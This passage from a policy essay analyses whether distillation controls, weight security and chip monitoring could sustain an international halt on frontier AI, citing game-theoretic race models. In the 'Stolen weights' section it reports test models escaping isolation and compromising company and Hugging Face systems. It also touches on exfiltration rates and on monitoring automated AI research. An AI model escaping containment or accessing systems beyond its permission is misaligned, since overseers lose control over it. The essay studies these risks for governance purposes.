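Most critics of these measures accept that companies should stop customers who use false identities, but they object to rules against distillation itself. Fedasiuk argues that a ban would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three frontier developers while harming everyone else. Fedasiuk wants the government to impose sanctions for the fraud but not to restrict distillation.

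Sokhansanj makes the legal version of this argument. Copyright fits distillation badly because a model can't be an author, patent law because a distiller doesn't copy the patented method, and trade secret law because the company sells its model's answers to anyone with an account. American computer-crime law could apply when someone returns under a false name after the company has cut them off. Sokhansanj fears that a new property right in model outputs would let frontier developers learn from everyone else while preventing anyone from learning from them. The kind of law Anthropic wants could have that effect unless it defined the offence by the deception involved.

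In Interconnects, Lambert worries most about academics and small companies. Many of them build on Chinese open-weight models, which a broad law could make legally risky to use, and Lambert thinks replacements would take at least six months to develop and win users. Lambert also expects Chinese companies to keep distilling regardless of American law, so the law would mainly restrain people who obey it. If *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, by a Zyphra researcher, is right that losing access would barely slow Chinese companies, a broad law would do a lot of harm for little benefit.

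These arguments are about a race. In a halt, access controls would be meant to keep followers from coming within reach of a breakout, and governments might accept more harm to competition for that. The practical objections would remain, including that many honest customers send requests that look like a distiller's.

### How time changes the odds

In a race, defenders have to start again with every release because followers quickly switch to the new model, as MiniMax did. Under a halt, companies would protect the same models for years. They could find weaknesses one at a time, share what they learn with each other, and refuse risky customers without worrying about soon losing their other customers to a newer model.

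Followers would also gain from the extra time, because the answers they collected would not go out of date. No better teacher model would appear during a halt, so an answer collected in the first year would be as good in the twentieth. In a race, answers from a two-year-old model are of little use to a developer whose own model has already surpassed it. Once one follower has trained on the answers and published its model, every other developer can learn from that model too.

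Suppose a follower needs 100 billion tokens from a teacher model and could collect them in two months without controls. If controls block 90% of its attempts, collection takes ten times as long, or 20 months. In a race, the leader will have long since replaced the teacher by then. In a 30-year halt, 20 months is only about a twentieth of the halt. Even if controls blocked 99%, collection would take less than 17 years.

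The earlier equation for the gap between leader and follower gives similar results when it starts from the same six-month gap. If blocking 90% of collection cuts the strength of distillation, k, from 1 to 0.1, the follower is about 16 months behind after two more years of racing. In a mutual halt with no other progress, the gap shrinks as follows.

| Time since the halt began | No controls | 90% blocked | 99% blocked |
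|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 months | 5.4 months | 5.9 months |
| 2 years | 0.8 months | 4.9 months | 5.9 months |
| 10 years | Almost none | 2.2 months | 5.4 months |
| 30 years | None | 0.3 months | 4.4 months |

A 90% block would therefore preserve most of the lead through a halt of one or two years, but almost none through a halt of thirty years. In a one-sided halt, the same controls would lengthen the follower's catch-up time only from about 8 months to 11, because most of its progress would come from its own research.

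These figures probably overstate how well the controls would work. A follower with a tenth of the access would request the most useful answers first and train on them several times, so it would lose less than nine-tenths of the benefit. But the calculation holds defences constant, and defences that improved every year would slow distillation increasingly over time.

### Stolen weights

Access controls protect a lead only while the model's weights stay secret. Someone who steals the weights can get unlimited answers, complete reasoning and every token probability without the API, and can also run or retrain the model itself.

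The standard analysis is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published for the research organisation RAND in 2024. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws, and described five levels of security. The first should stop amateurs, and the fifth should stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them. The team judged that no company could reach the fifth level at the time and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. They advised companies to keep copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access.

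The levels are still a useful yardstick, but the assessment describes what companies needed two and a half years ago and is not a current audit of any of them. The June memorandum offers the kind of government help that RAND had called for, including better physical security for data centres, which GovExec (2026) also highlights. Participation is voluntary, and the memorandum sets no required security level. Developers now have to guard against their own models as well as against spies. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolation and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to an OpenAI account that Hansen cites. As far as that account shows, the models stole no weights.

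The longer a halt lasts, the more likely it is that someone will steal a model. If the chance of a model being stolen is 2% a year and each year is independent, the chance is 4% over two years and 45% over thirty. At 5% a year, it is 79% over thirty. Nobody knows the yearly rate, but it would have to be very low for the weights to stay secret that long. Someone might also steal the weights before the halt begins and reveal the theft only years later.

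A halt would also make theft easier to prevent. Developers would no longer need large research teams working on the weights every day, and they could move their strongest models to a few supervised sites and strictly limit how fast data leaves the machines. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about three months, which would give guards time to notice. Such a limit is more practical for a model with few users than for one that serves millions, because a popular service sends out a great deal of text every day.

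### The promise to share the benefits

Anthropic's May paper recommends both restricting foreign access to American models and exporting American AI to the rest of the world. In a race, a company can do both by selling to allies and refusing rivals. A treaty that halted AI development would need those rivals to join, and each control in the table would make the treaty's offer of continued access to existing models less attractive.

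A country that joined would want more than a chat service. Its hospitals might want to see the reasoning behind a diagnosis. Its companies would want to adapt models to local languages and run them at home, where no foreign government could switch them off. But a follower needs the same visible reasoning and local copies for distillation. If the leader refused to provide these, members could fairly complain that they had given up their own AI development in return for a service the leader controlled.

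The Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of nuclear power creates a similar tension, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. One compromise is to sell a country reactor fuel instead of the enrichment plant. The equivalent for AI would be to sell a model's answers but not its weights. This would be a weaker safeguard, because a buyer with enough of the answers can train another model to have some of the ability that produced them, whereas buying reactor fuel doesn't help a country learn to enrich uranium.

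Negotiators could reduce the conflict by restricting some skills more than others. If a follower distilled a model's knowledge of medicine or farming, it would gain something the treaty was supposed to share anyway. The restrictions could then focus on cyberattacks and AI research. Anthropic, for example, limits Fable's help with building frontier models. Programming would be the hardest case because it is among the most valuable services a model provides, but it is also the skill that the largest distillation campaigns targeted and much of the work of building a better AI.

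## Does catching up make a halt unstable?

Access controls can delay followers, but in a halt lasting decades some would probably reach the capped frontier anyway. People who study AI agreements disagree about how that would affect a mutual halt. Some expect it to break the agreement, some think it would help hold the agreement together, and others think it would make little difference because chips and inspections matter much more.

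### The case that it breaks the agreement

If a leader joins a halt, its lead shrinks. If it ever plans to leave, it should therefore leave early, while it is still ahead of everyone, because after ten years the others would have caught up.

Catching up also puts more countries within reach of a prohibited model. When only the leader is close to building one, the others have just one country to watch, but once ten countries have equally good models, each must watch nine others. Suppose each country within reach has a 2% chance per year of trying to build one, independently of the rest. Over ten years, the chance that at least one country tries is 18% if one is within reach and 64% if five are.

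Fear of coming second could make this worse. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals who see coming second as an unlimited loss keep racing no matter how large the shared catastrophe might be, and they deploy early to act before each other. During a halt, a country that only suspected a rival of cheating might reason the same way.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that a slowdown could make a later race faster, because chips accumulate, and so do software techniques that the rules forbid anyone to use. Forethought argues that a defector could gain a large advantage almost at once by applying the banned techniques, and that more companies and countries would be able to do so as the years passed. How serious this drawback is depends on how dangerous AI development would have been without a deal. Forethought considers it small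 for someone who thinks a runaway acceleration is 99% likely to cause human extinction. It could be very large if the risk was only 10% and a lack of chips would otherwise have prevented the acceleration. The paper criticizes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which keeps research going in public. MIRI's draft restricts research, so fewer techniques would accumulate under it if the restrictions worked.

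### The case that it holds the agreement together

Followers benefit from a halt. They get closer to the frontier each month they stay in it, at little cost, whereas leaving would put them in a race against a stronger opponent. Catching up also makes equal limits on training easier to accept. Without it, the limits would preserve the ranking that existed when they began, and a country that expected to stay second for thirty years would have little reason to sign.

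Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further and makes catching up part of the plan. It would publish all AI research and let dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier, while delaying superintelligence until 2040.

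However, this incentive lasts only until the follower catches up with the old models. After that, it needs another reason to stay in the halt, such as fear of dangerous AI, a share of the benefits, or the prospect of punishment. Friedman's objection also applies, since the concessions that attract Beijing may put off Washington.

A leader could foresee all this before signing. One that was unwilling to lose its lead would probably refuse to join, so catching up may threaten the negotiations more than the resulting agreement. The agreement would be in more danger if followers caught up faster than the leader expected, or if a new government that had never wanted the deal took office.

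### The case that it hardly matters

A follower that catches up during a mutual halt gets a model that negotiators had already decided the world could tolerate. More parties would own such models, but no model would be more dangerous than before. To build a stronger one, the follower would still need thousands of chips working together for months, which inspectors are looking for. On this view, the stability of a halt depends mainly on how well it controls chips, and the quality of each party's models matters little.

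The argument assumes that the controls on chips prevent a quick breakout and that nobody can use a tolerable model to get around them.

### When leaving pays

A country that wants to build a prohibited model must finish before the others can stop it. Leaving therefore pays only if

time to build < time to detect + time to respond

In an illustrative halt, the leader needs 9 months to build a prohibited model, 3 to prepare and 6 to train it. Each follower needs 24 months, because it must take 15 months to reach the capped frontier before doing the same work. The other members need 12 months to respond to a violation, 4 to detect it and 8 to stop it.

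Before anyone catches up, only the leader can break out. It needs 9 months and would finish with 3 months to spare, while a follower would finish a year too late. Once the followers have caught up, they also need 9 months, so every party can break out. On these numbers, catching up destabilises the halt.

In the example, though, each country has full use of its chips from the day it leaves, and monitoring could change that. Inspectors could keep the chips in known facilities and fit them with locks that a departing country would need months to defeat. Other members could seize or disable some of the chips.

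| Chips a departing country can use | Leader | Follower before catching up | Follower after catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them at once | 9 months | 24 months | 9 months |
| All of them, after 6 months of defeating locks | 15 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| A third of them | 21 months | 36 months | 21 months |
| None, so it must build new AI infrastructure | 10 years or more | 10 years or more | 10 years or more |

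With locks, a follower that is still behind needs the same 24 months as before, because it can work on the locks while it catches up. Losing two-thirds of the chips triples the training time from 6 months to 18. In every row except the one with unrestricted chips, nobody can finish within 12 months, whether or not the followers have caught up.

The ten-year figure comes from Scher and colleagues, who raise breakout as an objection to their own plan. If the chips still exist, a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. If the members had decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

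Faster detection would also help. If inspectors noticed a violation within days, the response would be complete after about 8 months, when even a leader with all its chips would still need another month. MIRI's draft provides for challenge inspections within 24 hours when members have credible concerns. It also requires a country that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, but a country planning a breakout would be very unlikely to withdraw formally.

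The response also has to be believable. Barnett warns that leaders might be unwilling to use force against another country's AI projects, even in an extreme case. The response time in the example would then have no limit, and anyone with enough chips could break out. But Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to act against others.

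A country that could break out of the halt might still choose not to, because it feared the model it would be building or what the others would do afterwards. Catching up also reduces what a country could gain by leaving. A leader that left on the first day could hope to have the strongest AI to itself for more than a year, but if it left after the others had caught up, it could expect several of them to start building at the same time.

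### Why a close race is a dangerous one

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known formal argument that it is dangerous for competitors to be close in capability. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

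The teams also mind losing to one another. The model measures how much by a single number, the enmity e, which is the same for every team. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If every team knows the capabilities of the others, and the top team leads the second by Δ, the top team's safety is

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. At this level it isn't worth the second team's while to take the extra risk needed to win. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which still means a 70% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 raises that to 90%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety that a given lead allows, but if the top two teams are exactly level, the leader takes no precautions at all, however mild the enmity.

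More teams make the race closer on average. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a later model in which a more fragmented industry likewise puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed.

This model supports the fear of catching up less strongly than it seems to, because it differs from a halt in several ways. It assumes that somebody always builds the AI and that the winner takes everything. There are no inspectors or penalties, and each team chooses once, with no chance to see what a rival does and respond. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could make agreements to move away from the outcome the model describes. Capability in the model also covers everything that helps a team win, so two countries with equally good AI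 models but very different numbers of chips would not have equal capability.

The model is therefore of little use for predicting whether a halt will hold, but it helps considerably in predicting what would happen if the halt failed. If parties caught up during the halt, the race would resume closer than before, with more serious contenders and less opportunity for caution. Catching up could make a collapse more harmful even if it didn't make one more likely.

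Catching up may have the opposite effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a July 2026 study with human participants, suggests that being behind pushes people toward unsafe development. If governments behave the same way, a follower that has caught up has one less reason to be reckless. The experiment is a simplified game, so it is weak evidence about how governments behave.

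### Rivals who can stop and wait

A newer model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), resembles a halt more closely because the players can slow down, watch each other and start again. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate. Whenever the best AI model is ahead of that knowledge, there is some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

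In one stable pattern of behaviour, the leader pauses or slows down at a chosen point while the follower races to catch up. Once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety does. Catching up makes this restraint possible. The follower has a reason to hurry, because the longer the leader has to wait, the less attractive waiting becomes. By that reasoning, cheap distillation would help a pacing arrangement form.

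The firms can sustain this kind of joint pacing only if racing is dangerous enough. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full racing speed. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain joint pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, a permanent race is not stable. Between these two values, either can happen, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

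With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that expects its rival to race regardless gets a payoff of 0.3448 from racing at once and 0.3396 from slowing down first, so it races, although both firms would do better if both paced themselves. The leader also keeps racing if safety is so far behind that the wait would be too long.

In the model's version of the breakout condition, each firm can hide new capabilities for a fixed time, and pacing at intermediate levels of danger survives only if that time is below a limit. With the same values (a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard), the limit is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Raising the hazard by half makes the limit about seven times as long, because a firm that cheats also exposes itself to the disaster.

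This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that the teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. But their model covers a single race, where a team that knows a rival is close has reason to cut its precautions. Under a continuing agreement, each side can use the same knowledge to confirm that the other is still complying.

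Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But the firms in their model care about profits and have no way to punish cheating except by racing. Governments may care more about military power, and they can use sanctions or sabotage. The model supports the claim that catching up can make an agreement more stable, but only if both sides fear the danger.

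### A short lead and a long wait

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argues for an international deal because of the same shortage of time that worries the leader. He thinks safety needs far more time than the American lead provides. The group does not think developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

The group's modelling of Amodei's proposals supports the same conclusion. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a stronger model in its own research would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day period that Anthropic is trying out would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland considers these delays useful but far too short.

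He recommends an early American pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down. The group is willing to let followers catch up only inside a verified deal, because outside one nothing would stop them from going further.

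Governments have not come near such a deal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that President Trump said on 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, that the two had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of the meeting gave little more detail. Earlier that week, the Communist Party's theory journal had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down.

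In Forethought's work on losing the lead, Parrack thinks the United States could accept parity in models because its lead in compute would let it field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. He assumes that companies keep deploying AI while they slow their research, so his argument would also apply to a halt that let existing models run. Forethought's piece on dry tinder warns that the chips behind that lead also make a breakout faster. A large stock of compute therefore makes parity less threatening to the leader, but it also gives rivals more reason to fear the leader.

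The AI Futures Project's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. If China detected a violation, it would destroy the data centres. Friedman describes a matching arrangement for Chinese data centres in Canada. Regardless of how good anyone's models were, this would shorten the response in the breakout condition from months to perhaps days, and a violator would have to replace its chips before it could continue.

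Friedman objects that such exposed data centres could invite a first strike or an attack during a false alarm, because each side would fear losing the chance to use them. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack, whereas the data centres would be valuable and easy to destroy. He also cites the plan's own estimate of about a 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That figure covers every cause of failure, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from catching up.

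### Countries outside the agreement

Some followers would never join a halt. MIRI accepts that a single reckless project outside the coalition could undo everyone else's caution, but argues that an agreement can work without universal membership if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

Coalition members would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders and would stop them from renting the coalition's computers. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so the outsiders' stock would gradually lose its value. Members would also forbid their own citizens and companies to help prohibited projects anywhere. A country that joined would get access to supervised computing and help paying for monitoring. A country that stayed out and moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or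 destruction of its hardware.

Distillation does little to weaken the halt. An outsider can download a strong open-weight model and train on its answers, but surpassing that model takes many chips. For example, if a prohibited model needed 10^27 FLOP, an outsider with 1,000 H100s would take about 33 years to train it.

Algorithms are the weaker point. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, the outsider could wait three years and then train an equally capable model in about 15 months. MIRI thinks that a country with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. But the outsider wouldn't have to do all the research itself if it could use what others published or hire people who had left member countries.

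Inside the coalition, the same trend would gradually weaken the protection from chip monitoring. In the example with locked chips, a breakout takes 15 months, including 6 months of training. A threefold yearly gain would halve the training time in under eight months. Anyone with a model at the capped frontier could then finish a breakout within 12 months, which is how long a response takes. If research restrictions held the gain to 20% a year, halving the training time would take nearly four years. Either way, members would have to keep strengthening the locks or speeding up their response.

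Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also says coordination gets harder as AI development spreads to more countries, because each has to be persuaded. Catching up would contribute to that spread, even if it brought nobody closer to a prohibited model.

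MIRI also describes how an agreement could collapse. One country rushes to build superintelligence, and the others, unsure that they can stop it, abandon the agreement and join the race. Followers that had caught up could join sooner, which might deter the first country from breaking the agreement or might turn a single violation into a general race.

### When existing models can do the research

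The claim that catching up hardly matters is weakest if models at the capped frontier can already automate AI research. A follower that copied one could use it to find algorithms that need less compute, which could let the follower train a prohibited model on the chips it already had.

Barnett points out that such models could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, which a compute cap on training doesn't restrict. They would also make limits on research much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues count on so few people being able to do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, that governments can interview and keep track of them, but nobody can interview every copy of a model. If automated research raised the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to tenfold, the safety margin in the example with locked chips would last less than four months.

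In that situation, every follower that caught up would become another source of discoveries, which would help the next follower catch up. The models left running would no longer be tolerable in the sense the argument requires. A leader would have good reason to fear parity even if it trusted the inspectors' count of chips.

It is uncertain how much of this ability distillation could pass on. Research consists of long tasks whose results are often hard to judge, and distilled agents have tended to stall on long tasks and do worse on unfamiliar ones. But some results are easy to check, such as whether a new training method reaches the same result with less compute, and a follower could use reinforcement learning on those tasks to improve a mediocre student. Stealing the model would avoid the problem. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues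 that a stolen automated researcher would erase the American advantage at the worst possible moment, leaving no lead to use for safety work.

A shortage of chips might still hold the followers back. Researchers have to test their ideas, and an automated researcher with 16 chips can run only small experiments, which may not show what works in a large model. Forethought considers it possible that such bottlenecks would prevent a runaway acceleration. If they do, control of chips remains the deciding factor even in this case.

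Developers are trying to build these models. In the November essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei says that AI can't yet build its own successors without human intervention but may soon be able to. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports. Plan A would prohibit rapid acceleration driven by automated research, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

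To enforce such a rule, inspectors would have to check what existing models were doing as well as what developers were training. Prohibited work would be hard to recognise because much AI research is ordinary programming. An inspector who found a model making code run faster would have to work out whether the code was for a bank's software or a training run.
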